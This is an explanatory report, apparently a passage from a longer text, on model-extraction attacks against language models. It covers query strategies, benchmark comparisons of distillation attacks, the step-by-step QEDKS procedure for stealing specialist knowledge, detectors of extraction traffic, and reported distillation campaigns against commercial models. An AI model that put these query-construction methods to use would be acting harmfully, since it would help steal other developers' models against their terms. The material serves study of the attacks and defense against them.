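Pre-training explains most of this. BERT's parameters already capture a great deal about how words relate, so the queries only have to convey the task. Krishna and colleagues checked this with QANet, a small question-answering network that starts from random weights. QANet scored 79.5 when trained on the victim's answers to the original SQuAD questions, 58.9 with Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with nonsense queries. Switching from the original questions to Wikipedia queries lowered QANet's score by about 21 points, but BERT's by only 4.5.

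Starting from a stronger network also helped more than starting from the same network as the victim. When the victim was BERT, a copy that started from XLNet, a rival model, scored higher than one that started from BERT, by 3 points with Wikipedia queries and 2 points with nonsense queries.

The copy also learns partly from the rules used to construct the queries. Three people tried to answer SQuAD-style nonsense questions on which five separately trained victims all agreed. They looked for words shared by the question and the paragraph, but their answers matched the victims' exactly only 22% of the time, compared with 77% for real questions. Word overlap explains some of what the copy learns, but most of these questions and answers made no sense to the three people.

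The five victims had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their answers to real test questions closely matched one another, with an average F1 of 90.4. The average fell to 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on nonsense queries. Much of what a copy learns from nonsense is therefore specific to one victim and has little to do with the task.

When Krishna and colleagues kept only the queries on which the victim models agreed most, the copies were consistently better than those trained on random subsets of the same size. *Army of Thieves* does nearly the opposite, choosing pictures on which several copies disagree. This may be because the victim's answer can still teach the copies something about a real picture they disagree on, while nonsense text may cause disagreement only because it has no stable answer. An attacker could not apply the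 agreement rule as tested, because it needs several models trained on the victim's data. Krishna and colleagues suggest measuring agreement among copies instead, but did not test this.

On BoolQ, the copy trained on nonsense text did not converge. The copy trained on Wikipedia text scored 66.8%, only slightly above the 62.1% from always giving the more common answer. With 471,350 queries, at an estimated cost of \$516, it reached 72.7%.

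The copies also matched their victims only on some inputs. The SQuAD copy trained on Wikipedia queries agreed with its victim at 86.6 F1 on real questions, but at 59.2 F1 on new Wikipedia queries like those in its training set.

The attack worked even less well when the victim could mark questions as unanswerable. In SQuAD 2.0, a third of the questions have no answer in the paragraph. A victim trained on it marked 97.2% of nonsense queries and 78.6% of Wikipedia queries as unanswerable, so the attacker learned little about answering. On questions that did have answers, the victim scored 82.1, the Wikipedia copy 67.6 and the nonsense copy 26.6. An attacker could discard most of the unanswerable queries, but would still have paid for them.

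A model's owner can easily recognize queries made from Wikipedia text or nonsense. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real MNLI and SQuAD inputs from Wikipedia queries, and it was right about 99% of the time. It did as well on nonsense queries, which it had not seen in training. They warn that the classifier may also reject honest customers who submit unusual text, and that an attacker could design queries to get past it.

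### When the answer is a whole text

A modern language model such as Llama or Claude returns a written answer instead of a label. It produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If the prompt is $x$ and the victim's answer is the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the usual way to train the copy is to lower

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

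where $q$ is the probability that the copy gives to the victim's next token. This is the hard-label loss from image classification, added up over the answer. A 300-token answer gives the attacker 300 hard labels for one query, though neighboring tokens are far from independent.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark from October 2026, compares six attacks that use such answers. The victim was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a public model with 70 billion parameters. The copy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Each attack could send 1,000 prompts.

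Four of the attacks took their prompts from a fixed pool of 100,000, of which 80% came from real conversations with chatbots and the rest from eleven public question sets. The researchers shuffled the pool once and gave each attack the first 1,000 prompts, which amounts to random sampling. SeqKD, the simplest attack, trains the copy directly on the answers, so it serves as the random baseline.

The other two attacks construct their prompts. Model Leeching puts questions from the pool into templates, then trains the copy only on the final answer it extracts from each response. QEDKS starts with three prompts, builds 498 more from templates, and then makes 499 follow-up questions from the victim's answers.

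Accuracy in the table is the average over six public tests of science, general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and arithmetic. Response similarity measures how close the copy's wording is to the victim's on 3,000 other prompts. It is computed with a language network and is about 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

| Attack | Prompts | Training | Mean accuracy | Response similarity |
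|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Random from pool | Victim's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| SODA | Same as SeqKD | SeqKD, then preferring the victim's answers to the copy's | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| LoRD | Same as SeqKD | Victim's answers paired with the copy's own attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Same as SeqKD | Fooling a network that tells the copy's answers from the victim's | 55.80% | 0.148 |
| Model Leeching | Pool questions in templates | Extracted answers only | 61.05% | 0.073 |
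| QEDKS | Templates and follow-ups | Victim's answers | 59.10% | 0.349 |

Constructed prompts did not beat random ones on accuracy. QEDKS was 2 points behind SeqKD, and Model Leeching tied with it. QEDKS had the highest response similarity, but by only 0.011. Model Leeching's similarity was low largely because its copy was trained on bare answers and so learned to leave out the explanations that the victim writes around them.

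Training affected accuracy more than the choice of prompts did. The first four attacks used the same prompts and answers, yet their accuracy varied by more than 5 points.

### What the comparison can't separate

The benchmark gives no score for the victim or for the 8B model before copying, so the table does not show how much any attack improved the model. Under the training settings, SeqKD adjusts the copy once for every 32 answers, so with 100 prompts it makes at most four small adjustments. That copy scored 60.70%, which is probably close to the 8B model's score before copying. If so, 1,000 random prompts added less than half a point, and QEDKS made the copy slightly worse.

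SeqKD and QEDKS differ in their training as well as their prompts. QEDKS went through its data twice instead of once, adjusted the copy after every 16 answers, and used a learning rate ten times as high, which changes the copy more at each step. The researchers deliberately kept each attack's own training procedure, which makes sense for comparing complete attacks but not for measuring the effect of the queries.

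The fixed pool also had the advantage of including training questions from the same collections as five of the six tests. These made up 8.75% of the pool. The researchers removed exact duplicates of test questions, but similar questions can still help. Most of QEDKS's shortfall came from two of those five tests, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which measure common sense. QEDKS scored highest of the six attacks on TruthfulQA, the only test without training questions in the pool, but its lead over SeqKD was about 17 questions out of 817.

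Chance may also account for some of the differences. In a later experiment on rewritten answers, apparently with the same models and budget, the ordinary SeqKD copy scored 58.29%, down from 61.10% earlier. That gap is larger than the one between SeqKD and QEDKS, and the benchmark does not explain it.

With another pair of models, QEDKS reached 63.34% accuracy and SeqKD 57.62%. The victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the copy started as Qwen2.5-7B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions. A base model can improve more from any set of good answers, so heavier training may have helped QEDKS here as much as its prompts did.

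One experiment with this pair does include the untrained copy, which chose the same option as the victim on 27.8% of 508 multiple-choice questions. Copying with SeqKD on a thousand random prompts did not improve agreement, which was 25.2% afterward, while QEDKS raised it to 46.7%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer trained to follow instructions in the usual way, agreed with the victim on 70.5%.

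*"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2024) reports better results for elaborate training. With randomly drawn questions about everyday physical situations, LoRD stopped improving after about 87% fewer queries than ordinary training on the victim's answers, and it usually scored higher with the same number of queries. But in the 2026 benchmark, LoRD was nearly 4 points less accurate than ordinary training. Both results show that the training method can change how many queries an attack needs, even when the queries are chosen the same way.

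### More prompts did not give better copies

The benchmark repeated four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 prompts. Each cell gives accuracy, then response similarity.

| Attack | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70%, 0.343 | 61.10%, 0.337 | 60.54%, 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86%, 0.344 | 61.12%, 0.338 | 61.44%, 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68%, 0.337 | 61.05%, 0.073 | 56.30%, −0.009 |
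| QEDKS | 59.88%, 0.350 | 59.10%, 0.349 | 57.69%, 0.350 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts raised accuracy by 0.6 points for SODA and lowered it for the other three. In the image experiments, larger budgets nearly always helped, but with diminishing returns.

The fall in similarity for SeqKD and SODA seems to come from repetition in the copies' answers. At 10,000 prompts, 46% of the four-token sequences in an average SeqKD answer were repeats, up from 12% at the smaller budgets. Such repetition makes a copy's answers unlike the victim's, however good the prompts were. The benchmark used the same training settings for all budgets, so better settings might have allowed the extra answers to help.

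QEDKS avoided this problem and kept the same similarity throughout, but its accuracy fell by 2 points. Its prompts all derive from three starting questions, so a larger budget may add more prompts like those it already has. At 10,000 prompts it was almost 3 points less accurate than SeqKD.

### Constructed prompts are easier to detect

The benchmark also tested whether an owner could detect the prompts, using three detectors that examine queries in batches of 50. A separate network turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. MMD measures how much a batch as a whole differs from ordinary traffic. SEAT checks for an unusual number of similar pairs. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues built for images, checks the distances between queries.

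MMD and SEAT flagged all 20 batches from QEDKS. Of the 20 SeqKD batches, MMD flagged none and SEAT flagged one. PRADA flagged no QEDKS batches and one SeqKD batch. MMD and SEAT probably flagged QEDKS more often because its templates and follow-ups produce many prompts with similar wording on a few topics, whereas real users wrote most of the prompts in SeqKD's fixed pool.

The test included only four batches of honest traffic. MMD and SEAT flagged none of them, but with so few batches, the false-alarm rates of both methods remain very uncertain. The researchers did not test Model Leeching's prompts, so the finding about constructed prompts comes from only one attack.

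### QEDKS in its own tests

*Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents QEDKS, a method designed to copy only what a model knows about a specialized field when the attacker knows little about that field.

1. The attacker sends a few general prompts and collects the specialized terms that keep appearing in the answers.
2. For each term, the attacker writes four questions, asking for its definition, its types, its function and the larger whole it belongs to.
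3. The copy answers the questions that are waiting. The attacker sends the victim the one on which the copy is least certain.
4. If the victim's answer covers several topics, the attacker asks a follow-up question about each. If it differs greatly from the copy's answer, the attacker asks the victim to explain the error.
5. From time to time, the attacker groups recent answers by meaning and asks about the topic with the fewest.

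This is active learning with invented questions in place of a pool, combining uncertainty with variety. The measure of uncertainty is perplexity,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right),$$

where the $y_t$ are now the tokens of the copy's own answer. If the copy gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. The less probable the tokens, the higher it gets.

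Li and colleagues gave each attack 500 queries. They compared QEDKS with their own versions of Model Leeching and EvoKD, another method that adapts to the copy's weaknesses. Both of these versions used the same 500 plain questions from public medical and economics collections. Their Model Leeching therefore sent relevant questions without any adaptation, which comes close to a random baseline. But they do not say how they picked the 500 questions, and they report no comparison with a general pool.

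The table gives the accuracy of copies that started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first three tests are medical or biochemical, and the others are financial. The results table lists the victim as ChatGPT-4.1, but another passage describes the victims as specially trained Llama models.

| Test | Victim | Copy before training | Plain questions | EvoKD | QEDKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 75.5% | 49.0% | 58.1% | 60.5% | 62.0% |
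| PubMedQA | 80.1% | 55.3% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 74.9% |
| ChemProt | 64.9% | 24.7% | 44.7% | 40.3% | 43.1% |
| FOMC | 67.1% | 41.0% | 48.5% | 43.5% | 54.0% |
| HeadLine | 88.3% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 80.9% | 83.9% |
| FPB | 73.0% | 65.9% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 68.8% |

Compared with the untrained copy in the table, plain questions raised accuracy by 9.7 points on average and QEDKS raised it by 12.0. The constructed prompts therefore account for about a fifth of QEDKS's gain. For copies that started as Google's Gemma-2 9B, the gains were 9.0 and 13.0 points.

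EvoKD and the plain-question attack used the same questions, but their results with Llama differed by up to 5 points. Chance and differences in procedure can evidently change results by about as much as QEDKS's advantage on most of these tests.

The count of 500 queries may also favor QEDKS. The published algorithm runs one round for each query in the stated budget, but each round can send the victim a second prompt asking for a correction, and finding the starting terms takes prompts too. The paper also says that QEDKS beat both rivals' final scores on MedQA with only 30% of its queries, but its accuracy at that point was 59.5%, which is above the 58.1% for plain questions and below EvoKD's 60.5%.

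The 2026 benchmark tested QEDKS without the step that chooses questions by perplexity. When Li and colleagues removed this kind of feedback in their own tests, accuracy fell by 3.1 points on MedQA and 0.1 on FOMC. The benchmark also covered much more than medicine or finance. QEDKS may still be useful for copying a specialist model, even if it doesn't help an attacker who wants general abilities.

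A method that builds questions from the victim's earlier answers can also end up asking questions that do little to improve the copy. *Let Them Steal* (2026) divides a model's knowledge into parts that improve a copy on a given task and parts that barely help. Grammar questions, for example, do little for a medical copy but are essential for one that corrects grammar. The paper proposes a defense, the "knowledge honeypot", that uses this difference to trap attackers. *MapSteal* (2026), a newer attack, also builds questions from earlier answers. It counts the questions already asked under each starting topic and uses the counts to divide the query budget, which should keep one topic from using most of it.

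### Large distillation campaigns

Companies that copy commercial models appear to aim at particular skills and to send far more prompts than were used in any of these experiments. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its language model Claude, against its terms of service, to train their own models.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
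|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against set criteria, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use over many steps, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating software tools |

Attackers could change their prompts quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

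Anthropic's account of how it recognized the campaigns resembles the benchmark's result for QEDKS. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill do not look like ordinary use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes much larger volumes. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Syzov, in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026), puts the total at almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, aimed mainly at reasoning, coding,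 data analysis and tool use.

The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says they extracted "billions of tokens" over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting in late 2024 or earlier. It lists software engineering as a target of several firms, and also lists legal work and creative writing for DeepSeek, mathematics for Moonshot AI, and customer service conversations for Alibaba.

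The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but their advisory does not measure how much distillation improved any model. Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

None of these reports includes a random baseline, so they don't show whether targeted prompts worked better than ordinary ones. Testing that would require training two copies of the same model, one on each kind of exchange, with the same number of exchanges for both. The reports do show which skills the companies are said to have wanted, and that they thought the answers worth collecting.

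Xu's Chinese article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* describes a comparison of answers that Anthropic published. A model trained on the full reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote before its answers scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. A model trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. The copy learned more from more detailed answers, as copies do when trained on soft labels instead of hard ones.

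In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. This figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic also said that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, had distilled the cybersecurity skills of leading American models.

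DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. After the September reports, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).
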